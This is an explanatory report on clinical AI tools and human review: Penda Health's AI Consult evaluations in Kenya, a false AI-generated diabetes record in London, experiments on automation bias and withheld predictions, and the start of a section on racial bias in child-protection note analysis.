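Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' own work, unlike the hospital alerts in Wisconsin, New York and Boston, which warn staff about patients. During a visit, AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to an LLM and displays a warning if the response identifies a possible mistake. The clinician then decides whether the warning is right.

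Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. In the NPR report, which Michigan Public carried as *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), she describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

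### From a typed note to a coloured alert

In Penda's first version, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four kinds of feedback (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). They did so in 47% of consultations over three months in 2024 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

The second version, launched in January 2025, runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the program sends everything typed so far to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green is a tick that needs no response. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a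 pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the notes.

The model produces no score, so Penda defines a red alert with words and examples instead of a numerical threshold. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that an early version raised red alerts for too many gaps in patients' histories, so the team wrote more lenient instructions. Staff can easily understand a definition in words, but they have to try new wording on real notes to find out how many alerts it adds or removes.

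### A child with vomiting

Korom and colleagues published several real notes with AI Consult's responses. In one, a child aged two and a half had vomited four times. The child had no fever, the throat was inflamed but had no pus, and a test for streptococcus, the usual cause of bacterial tonsillitis, was negative. A blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells. The clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis and didn't mention the anaemia.

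AI Consult correctly raised a red alert about the anaemia and suggested looking for its cause, for example with iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, although the published note shows no iron tests.

The diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the final note, and the published alert didn't flag it. A doctor reviewing this note could reasonably call the diagnosis a missed error, although a negative test doesn't rule out every bacterial infection. The diagnosis could also lead to an unnecessary antibiotic. Korom and colleagues present the visit as a success, which is fair only for the anaemia.

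The published visit has no false warning, so suppose that the clinician had also recorded an oxygen saturation of 95% and received a yellow alert for a low reading. That reading is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The first version of AI Consult made this mistake in a real visit. It also once expanded "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

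### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It also ran the software silently on the other clinicians' notes. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians in total, though the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, helped analyse and report the results, and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most of the others worked for Penda, so the study was largely the work of two organisations with an interest in its success. OpenAI also selected the 108 doctors who rated the notes, but they didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult or what the study was testing, which limits the scope for bias.

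The doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which followed a month of familiarisation, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The ratings also provide a rare check on records that software did not flag. This table gives the share of visits in which doctors found an error, by the last colour that AI Consult produced for that part of the visit, whether or not the clinician could see it:

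| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours contain useful information about diagnosis and treatment, but apparently none about tests. A green tick is weak reassurance, since doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick.

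Some of those errors are matters of opinion. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors were blinded, so their inconsistent ratings are unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, but they make it hard to say how many errors AI Consult misses.

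### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

At first, clinicians left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the group that couldn't see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each of them how their rate compared with their peers'. That share fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The share of visits that started in red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, which suggests that they were learning from earlier warnings.

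Coaching was probably only part of the reason for the improvement. In the first month, when responses were slow and red alerts didn't always appear, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, and its interval included zero. Penda's engineers fixed these problems at about the same time as the coaching.

Ranking clinicians by how often they leave a visit in red could also encourage them to do whatever the software suggests, since that is the easiest way to score well. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red. That isn't necessarily a good sign, because some red alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

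In Agweyu and colleagues' review of the first version, independent Kenyan doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of those cases (58%), but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. However, a later audit of the most serious cases found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually takes some effort. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how easily the software misled clinicians. Experiments that supply wrong advice on purpose can measure this more easily.

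Ignoring a correct warning can be just as serious. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, including one about a death in each group. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so nobody knows if the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had raised red alerts that were hidden from the clinician.

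The second death raises the difficult question of whether someone should watch the hidden alerts during a silent run and step in when a patient is in danger. Penda could have arranged this, but it would have needed a separate and much rarer alert for emergencies, because about 40% of visits in that group ended in red, far too many for anyone to follow up.

### A randomised trial of patients' health

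The 2025 study found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week after their visit. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. However, only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after that study ended and was designed to measure patients' health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled about 9,700 of their patients. PATH, a non-profit, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation funded it. Some of the authors worked for Penda, but none worked for OpenAI.

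The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Callers asked about these events, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which ones counted as treatment failure. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show a benefit. The result is still compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

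NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio, whereas the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If some clinics have more failures than others regardless of the software, the raw totals are misleading, so it is sensible to adjust for this. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. But the overall result changes direction after adjustment, so it needs more caution than "a 23% decrease" suggests.

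The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to AI Consult. But the trial can't rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, finding no linked events among 4,693 patients still allows a true rate of up to about one in 1,600, or about 250 serious events across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles in a year.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

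The trial also found that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and those of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this improvement in its headline and the lack of a significant change in patients' health below it. There are several possible reasons why the notes improved without a significant change in patients' health.

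Some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Doctors who rate a visit from its notes can't tell whether a missing examination was never done or just not written down. AI Consult often prompts clinicians for more detail, and in the 2025 study its users' notes became longer. A fuller note can also make the same prescription look more justified. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's own models rate the visits, one model's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. They acknowledge that the larger reduction may be because an LLM had already checked the notes.

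More specific measures in the trial gave similar results, with no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. The software seemed to change some prescriptions, though, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the LLM cost.

Even correcting a real error may make no difference within 14 days. Most people with a cold recover whether or not they take an unnecessary antibiotic. The child's anaemia was worth finding, but treating it probably wouldn't affect the trial's main outcome. Better care may occasionally even look like failure. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones, perhaps because some patients felt they needed an antibiotic and hadn't been given one.

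Clinicians also ignored many of the warnings. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in only 4.2% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians followed none of the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses involved following some or all of it. Partial corrections, such as adding an anaemia diagnosis without testing for its cause, may therefore be a bigger problem than ignoring the advice entirely.

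The control group may have benefited from the software too. If the trial's randomisation ignored the groups in the earlier study, about half of the returning clinicians in the control group had just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would make the two groups more alike.

Finally, the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a standard approximation is:

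patients per group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.5 is the trial's allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Adding its allowance for losing touch with 10% of patients gives these totals:

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50% (from 2% to 1%) | 7,700 |
| 25% (from 2% to 1.5%) | 36,000 |
| 13% (from 2% to 1.74%) | 142,000 |

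Treatment failures would fall by roughly 13% if they fell in proportion to the treatment errors in the 2025 study. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Without a trial of that size, the evidence supports AI Consult as a cheap way to improve notes and probably some decisions, but does not yet show that it makes patients healthier.

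### What the clinic would have to log

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda has a good deal of freedom over what it records. It already stores the notes, the colours and the final record. But these can't separate good outcomes from bad ones, as the child's visit shows:

| What the log shows | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A warning, then a change | The clinician corrected an error (the anaemia) | The clinician followed wrong advice or changed only the wording |
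| A warning, then no change | The clinician rejected a false alarm (the oxygen reading) | The clinician ignored or never saw a correct warning |
| No warning and no change | The care was sound | The software missed an error (the tonsillitis) |

To find out what happened after a warning, Penda would need the exact text of the note before and after the warning, and the times when the warning appeared on screen and the clinician acknowledged it. It would also need to know when the patient collected any medicine, because some clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, too late for a warning to help. The log should include the versions of the model and its instructions, so that staff can trace a recurring mistake to its source.

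As with Wisconsin's opioid alert, it would help to ask clinicians why they reject a warning. Answers such as "wrong", "already done" or "not possible here" would distinguish the false oxygen warning from a correct one that the clinic lacked the equipment to act on. But these answers are only the clinician's opinion, so Penda would also have to link the visit to later evidence, such as an iron test, a specialist's letter or a return visit.

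To estimate how many errors the software misses, independent doctors would have to read a random sample of green visits. They would need far fewer records than DWP's staff would, because the errors are so common. If a third of green visits contain a treatment error, a sample of 300 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

Even then, the doctors could only judge what the clinician wrote down. In three of the 12 safety reports, AI Consult couldn't have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary details or the patient left too early. To find errors like these, Penda would have to ask a second clinician to see a small random sample of patients before they go home.

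## A false diabetes record in London, and experiments on people who check AI output

A growing number of general practices in England use software to read incoming hospital letters and draft entries for patients' records. A member of staff checks each draft before filing it, whereas at Penda's clinics the software checks what people have written. NHS England (2025) lists document processing among the AI tools that practices increasingly use to reduce administrative work. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune magazine, describes a draft that was almost entirely false but still ended up in a patient's record.

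### An invitation to eye screening

A healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day he had a routine blood test, and the nurse asked him about the diagnosis. They looked through his record together and found summaries written by AI.

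He then requested his full records and traced the diabetes to an entry marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool made by Anima Health, which sells software to general practices. The entry had appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness, probably from coronary artery disease, and type 2 diabetes diagnosed late the year before. It also listed drugs and doses. The letter had supposedly come from "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

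Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that this was a one-off human error. He said a medical summariser, whose job is to condense letters for the record, noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. Anima did not respond to Nolan's questions.

### Where the process failed

Nobody has published the document that Annie processed, so the origin of the false details is uncertain. The address looks like a placeholder. Perhaps the text of the tonsillitis letter never reached the model, say because of a bad scan, and the model invented a letter to summarise. Or someone may have attached a sample letter to the wrong patient, in which case Annie could have summarised it accurately. Noble's account fits the bad scan slightly better, because the summariser must have had a genuine source to correct the draft against. The practice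 could settle the question by opening the original file.

Anima has described Annie's reliability inconsistently. In its *Release notes v1.3.12* (2023), Anima warned that Annie could generate false information and often guessed when there was little text to work from. That warning concerned reports on patients' own requests, but the same weakness could explain a summary of a letter that the model never received. Anima (2024) later advertised that Annie "can't miss anything" when promoting the document tool, although it also said that a practice's team would approve the results.

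If Noble is right, the summariser spotted the mistake, so automation bias doesn't explain the London error. In that case, the practice's system let the summariser file a draft they already knew was wrong. A safer design would keep the AI draft out of the record until the reviewer had confirmed the exact text to be filed, and would warn anyone who tried to file the original after editing it. A timestamped log of saved versions would also let an investigator check Noble's account.

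It is also unclear whether a clinician reviewed the draft. Annie was registered as a low-risk medical device, and Nolan writes that a clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters the record. Medical summarisers are often administrative staff. In an interview published by Anima (2025), the lead coder at another practice said the practice was training receptionists to process simpler documents, including letters from emergency departments.

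The practice learned of this error only because the patient had a blood test the day after he opened the letter. It may be right that the error was a one-off, but by the rule of three, staff would have to check about 3,000 filed summaries against the original letters and find no similar error to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

### From one entry to a list of patients

Nolan presumes that the false entry led to the screening invitation. This is likely, because a screening service needs a list of people with diabetes, and GP records are the obvious source. A sentence in a summary probably would not have put the patient on that list, so the practice had presumably also filed a diagnosis code, which other software can count and sort. Annie suggests both codes and summaries.

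Once the code was in his record, nobody needed to read the letter again. The screening service had no reason to doubt a diagnosis from his own practice. A doctor who later saw him with chest pain would find coronary artery disease in his history, and a program searching for patients at risk of a heart attack would count both that and the diabetes. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, so they might copy the false history too, and each copy would look like separate confirmation. Deleting the original entry might not remove him from lists that other organisations had already drawn up.

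Software can also act on such entries directly. In 2024, Anima was planning automated workflows that would check documents for a condition, such as abnormal blood fats, and then text and email the patient to book an appointment. It also promised to suggest the codes that earn practices funding under a national quality scheme. Practices could adjust how readily Annie suggested codes. A less sensitive setting would give staff fewer false suggestions to reject, but if it missed a patient's real diabetes, that patient would not be invited to screening.

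### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

A single case can't show how often reviewers catch errors, but researchers can measure this by planting errors. Biro and colleagues did so in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites, according to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, the doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

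Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five of the 20 noticed the problem with the child's message. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

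Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least four of the 20 must have edited the draft without correcting it. A manager who counts edits as evidence of checking would overestimate how carefully staff read.

With only 20 doctors, the 65% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. The study also had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts made care worse; some doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that a doctor who reviews a draft will usually correct its errors.

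Errors may be harder or easier to catch in live use than in the simulation. More than a fifth of the simulation's drafts contained a planted error, and reviewers who see far fewer errors may become less vigilant. However, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) also reports that drafts often missed clinical context, based on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. Frequent obvious faults may keep clinicians alert, but dealing with them takes time.

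### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Another 2025 experiment had a comparison group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

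Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If all the harm occurred in the other three, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, scores among those who consulted it fell by about 40 points on the cases with wrong advice. This rough estimate suggests that the average understates how much reading a wrong recommendation lowers a doctor's score.

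In this trial, 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect the doctors from its errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether software that is wrong half the time is worse than no software.

### When the software withholds its answer

If wrong advice misleads people, one solution is to hide the advice most likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction. The software answers the cases it can handle and leaves the rest to a person, much like the benefits system that refers only doubtful cases. The approach assumes that people will judge the cases left to them as well as they would have without any software.

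Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute breathing failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided on treatment for each condition separately.

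The clinicians worked on the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every score. For the other half, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". They also hid a few correct scores, about 11% of all those hidden, because no real system would identify its own errors perfectly.

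This table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was wrong or among the few correct ones chosen for withholding:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians missed 42 of every 100 treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 when they worked without AI, a statistically significant increase. The overall improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain, because Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the clinicians' own earlier work rather than with the other AI group.

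Missing a treatment may also be the worse error, because a few days of unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm than untreated pneumonia in someone already struggling to breathe. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that withholding the scores had solved part of the problem, and could overlook the patients who went without treatment.

Clinicians in the experiment always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones. But if tiredness had simply made them treat less, they would also have given fewer unneeded treatments, and they didn't. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A hospital's software would have to guess, so it would probably show some wrong scores and hide others.

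### Why silence can reassure

A patient might have both pneumonia and heart failure, while the screen gives pneumonia a score of 85 and COPD a score of 10, and shows only "the model defers to you" for heart failure. The clinician now has an explanation for the breathlessness and an antibiotic to prescribe, and could easily give heart failure less thought because it is the only condition without a score.

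Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as "no diagnosis", or given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. Every clinician in this group had to tick a box after the three cases without AI, and before seeing any of the model's scores, confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but this single reminder evidently didn't prevent the problem.

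The same pattern appeared in clinicians' diagnoses, so the message seems to have made them judge the hidden conditions less likely, rather than merely making them reluctant to prescribe. They did rate these cases as slightly harder, which is consistent with some hesitation.

People often have good reason to feel reassured when software raises no flag. In the falls example at the start, 50 of 1,000 notes concerned patients at risk, but only ten of the 865 unflagged notes did. An unflagged note therefore had a 1.2% chance of concerning a patient at risk, down from 5% for all notes. The lower figure applies only if the software read the note and gave it a low score. If the note was an unreadable scan, or the model gave no answer, the chance is still about 5%. Many worklists would show the same blank space in both situations.

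A worklist could separate the two with the labels "read, low score" and "not assessed". Managers could also send every unassessed record to a person who must enter a judgement before closing it. The experiment suggests the label alone might not be enough, because the message "the model defers to you" was already fairly clear. Requiring a written reason for ruling out each withheld condition might help, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test that.

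Experience with such tools may help too. Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points when the model withheld its scores, and by two points among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

### Ways to make review more effective

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer form their first judgment without its influence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this approach with 70 American doctors. Those who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82% on average, and those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored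 8.9 percentage points higher.

That trial provides little evidence about whether judging first protects people from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors. The result seems to count against judging first, but the AI alone scored higher than either group of doctors, and seeing good advice early is naturally helpful.

When doctors in the trial went first, the AI could read their answers. Its list, which was meant to be independent, then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Getting two independent opinions requires hiding the doctor's and the AI's answers from each other until both have finished. In a general practice, reading every letter before opening its summary would use up much of the time the summaries save, so staff might read the letter first only when the software proposes a new long-term diagnosis.

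Reviewers could check a summary more quickly if each statement linked to the sentence that supports it. If Annie made up the diabetes diagnosis, there would have been no supporting sentence to link to. But if the source was a sample letter attached to the wrong patient, the link would have led to a clear sentence about diabetes, so the reviewer would also need to see the name and date of birth on the original document.

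None of the experiments described here measured whether such links help reviewers catch more errors. A related tool, VeriFact, compares AI-drafted text with the patient's existing record before a clinician files the text. VeriFact's developers tested it on summaries of hospital stays from one data set, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. This comparison could have revealed that the London patient had not been prescribed any of the listed drugs. It would have more trouble with a correct new diagnosis, which would also be missing from the existing record, and it would confirm errors that staff had already copied into that record.

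Explanations are a riskier kind of help because a persuasive one can make a wrong answer more convincing. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Digital Health Insights reports on a study of skin images in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good, and people without medical training were especially easy to sway. A link to the source lets reviewers check the answer themselves instead of relying on an explanation that may only persuade them to agree.

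The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a later trial by Qazi's group. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

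The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect planted mistakes more easily than mistakes that all LLMs tend to make. A green light on a wrong recommendation could make doctors less careful.

A practice could plant errors in its own AI drafts to find out how many its staff catch. If they caught 16 of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. If they caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. The experiments show that planted errors can measure performance, but they don't show whether reviewers read more carefully when they expect planted errors. The test drafts would have to belong to fictitious patients, in a system that could not invite anyone to screening. Otherwise, a planted error that staff missed could create another false record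 like the one in London.

Limits on volume are meant to give staff enough time to check each document, but they have even less direct evidence behind them. Anima said in 2024 that processing a document by hand could take ten minutes or more and that its software could more than halve this. Someone who processed six letters an hour might now be expected to process twelve, or one every five minutes. If reading a letter properly takes four minutes, that leaves one minute to compare it with the summary, correct the codes and file the result. The practice in Anima's interview reported a smaller gain, of about 50%, and its two coders processed all the documents for roughly 8,000 patients.

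AI drafts save even less time on messages to patients, about 20 seconds each according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, so even a slightly more careful check would cancel out the saving. Managers could use planted errors to limit how many documents staff check per hour, raising the number gradually and stopping when staff begin to catch a smaller share of the errors.

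Better software doesn't remove the need for such measurements, because the number of errors that reach patients' records depends on the reviewers too:

errors filed = documents × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If software makes a serious error in 1% of the 1,000 documents a practice processes each week, and staff catch 80% of those errors, two false entries a week reach the records. If a new version halved the error rate to 0.5%, but staff then relaxed and caught only 60% of the errors, two a week would still reach the records.

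### When sign-off works

Practices often assure patients that people check everything. Chiddingfold Surgery's *Clinical Letter Processing With AI* (2026), for example, says that trained staff review and validate every code the software suggests. Noble similarly told Nolan that every document at the London practice "requires review by a human". By Noble's own account, a person reviewed the false summary and the practice still filed it.

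Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that organisations shouldn't assume that making someone responsible for checking makes the checking effective. They write about software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, but their argument also applies to letters. An invented hospital is fairly easy to notice, but an omission or a small change of meaning is not. Someone who expects to save time also has a reason to read quickly. Making the signer liable might settle who answers for a mistake, but it wouldn't give them more time or better information.

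Still, review can work well. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who revised their answers after reading the AI's analysis improved their final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. They had already thought about each case and had all the relevant information, and the AI was usually right. A coder filing hospital letters under time pressure has few of these advantages.

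The London nurse caught the error with much less effort, by asking the patient whether he had diabetes. He knew something that was not in the letter, the summary or the record. Practices could text patients whenever staff add a new long-term diagnosis and ask them to reply if it is wrong. But another NHS employee warned Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not realise that anything was wrong. A nurse or doctor would need to ask those patients in person.

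## Racial and gender bias in systems that read case notes

The mistake at the London practice could have happened to any patient whose letter went through Annie. Other mistakes affect some groups more often, and software with a good average score can still work badly for women or for Black families.

### Three sources of bias

Bias can start with the words staff use in case notes. *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) found that "whooped" was unusually common in one American county's notes about Black families, while near-synonyms such as "spanked" were not. A program that searches only for "spanked" would probably miss more of the incidents in notes about Black families.

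Keyword searches can miss notes that use a different word for the same thing, whoever the notes are about. The Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026) explains that one officer may record "smoking" and another "cigarettes", so staff often ran several searches to be sure. In October 2025 the ministry introduced a search that also recognises related meanings. A similar search could also help with "whooped" and "spanked" if its model treats them as similar.

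The model may also treat the same facts differently depending on whom they concern. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, an earlier test of GPT-3.5, had the model write reports on 200 patients while varying their race. The test found bias in how the model restated the patient's information in 16 reports and pronounced differences in diagnosis in 21. For some Black men, for instance, the model added a safari trip to South Africa that was not in their histories.

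Finally, some people are much more likely to have a record at all. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025) reports that Black children in New York City are six times more likely than white children to be investigated by child protection staff. According to a highly critical article in Defector, the city's risk score counts past involvement even if investigators found the case unsubstantiated, as they did in nearly 80% of cases in 2023. Two families in the same situation today can get different scores because someone once reported one of them. Software that reads case notes has the same problem, since a family that nobody has reported has no notes.

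No single test can detect all of these biases. Researchers can change the race or gender in a note and see whether the system's output changes. But the rest of the note stays as staff wrote it, so the test can't reveal bias in their wording, or anything about people without notes.

### Child protection notes in one American county

Field and colleagues studied 3.1 million notes that child protection staff wrote between about 2010 and 2020, a kind of data that researchers rarely see. The notes record visits, calls and other contacts with families. The researchers compared Black and white families using the race that staff had entered, which may differ from how the families would describe themselves.

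Notes on new reports of abuse or neglect were longer for Black families, averaging 1,485 words compared with 1,324 for white families, but once the agency had opened a case, staff wrote more per day about white families. Vocabulary differed more clearly than length. Words about punishment and basic needs, such as "belt" and "housing", were more common in notes about Black families, and words about drugs and treatment, such as "heroin" and "therapist", were more common in notes about white families. Much of this probably reflects why the families came to the agency's attention. The choice between "whooped" and "spanked" is more a matter of style, though not always the staff member's own, because staff often quoted the families.

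The researchers then tested whether adding notes to the county's risk tool would make it less fair. The tool helps staff decide which reports to investigate by predicting whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The original version used only structured data, such as earlier reports and prison records. Field and colleagues added 1,000 words from the past year's notes, after removing names. They flagged the quarter of children with the highest scores because the county had used that cut-off for mandatory investigation.

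| | All children, no text | All children, with text | Children with notes, no text | Children with notes, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged but not removed | 19.6% | 19.5% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Removed but not flagged | 44.0% | 43.6% | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Black minus white, flagged but not removed | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Black minus white, removed but not flagged | −2.9 points | −4.0 points | −0.9 points | −4.4 points |

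The first row gives the share of children who stayed at home but whom the tool flagged, and the second gives the share of removed children whom it missed.

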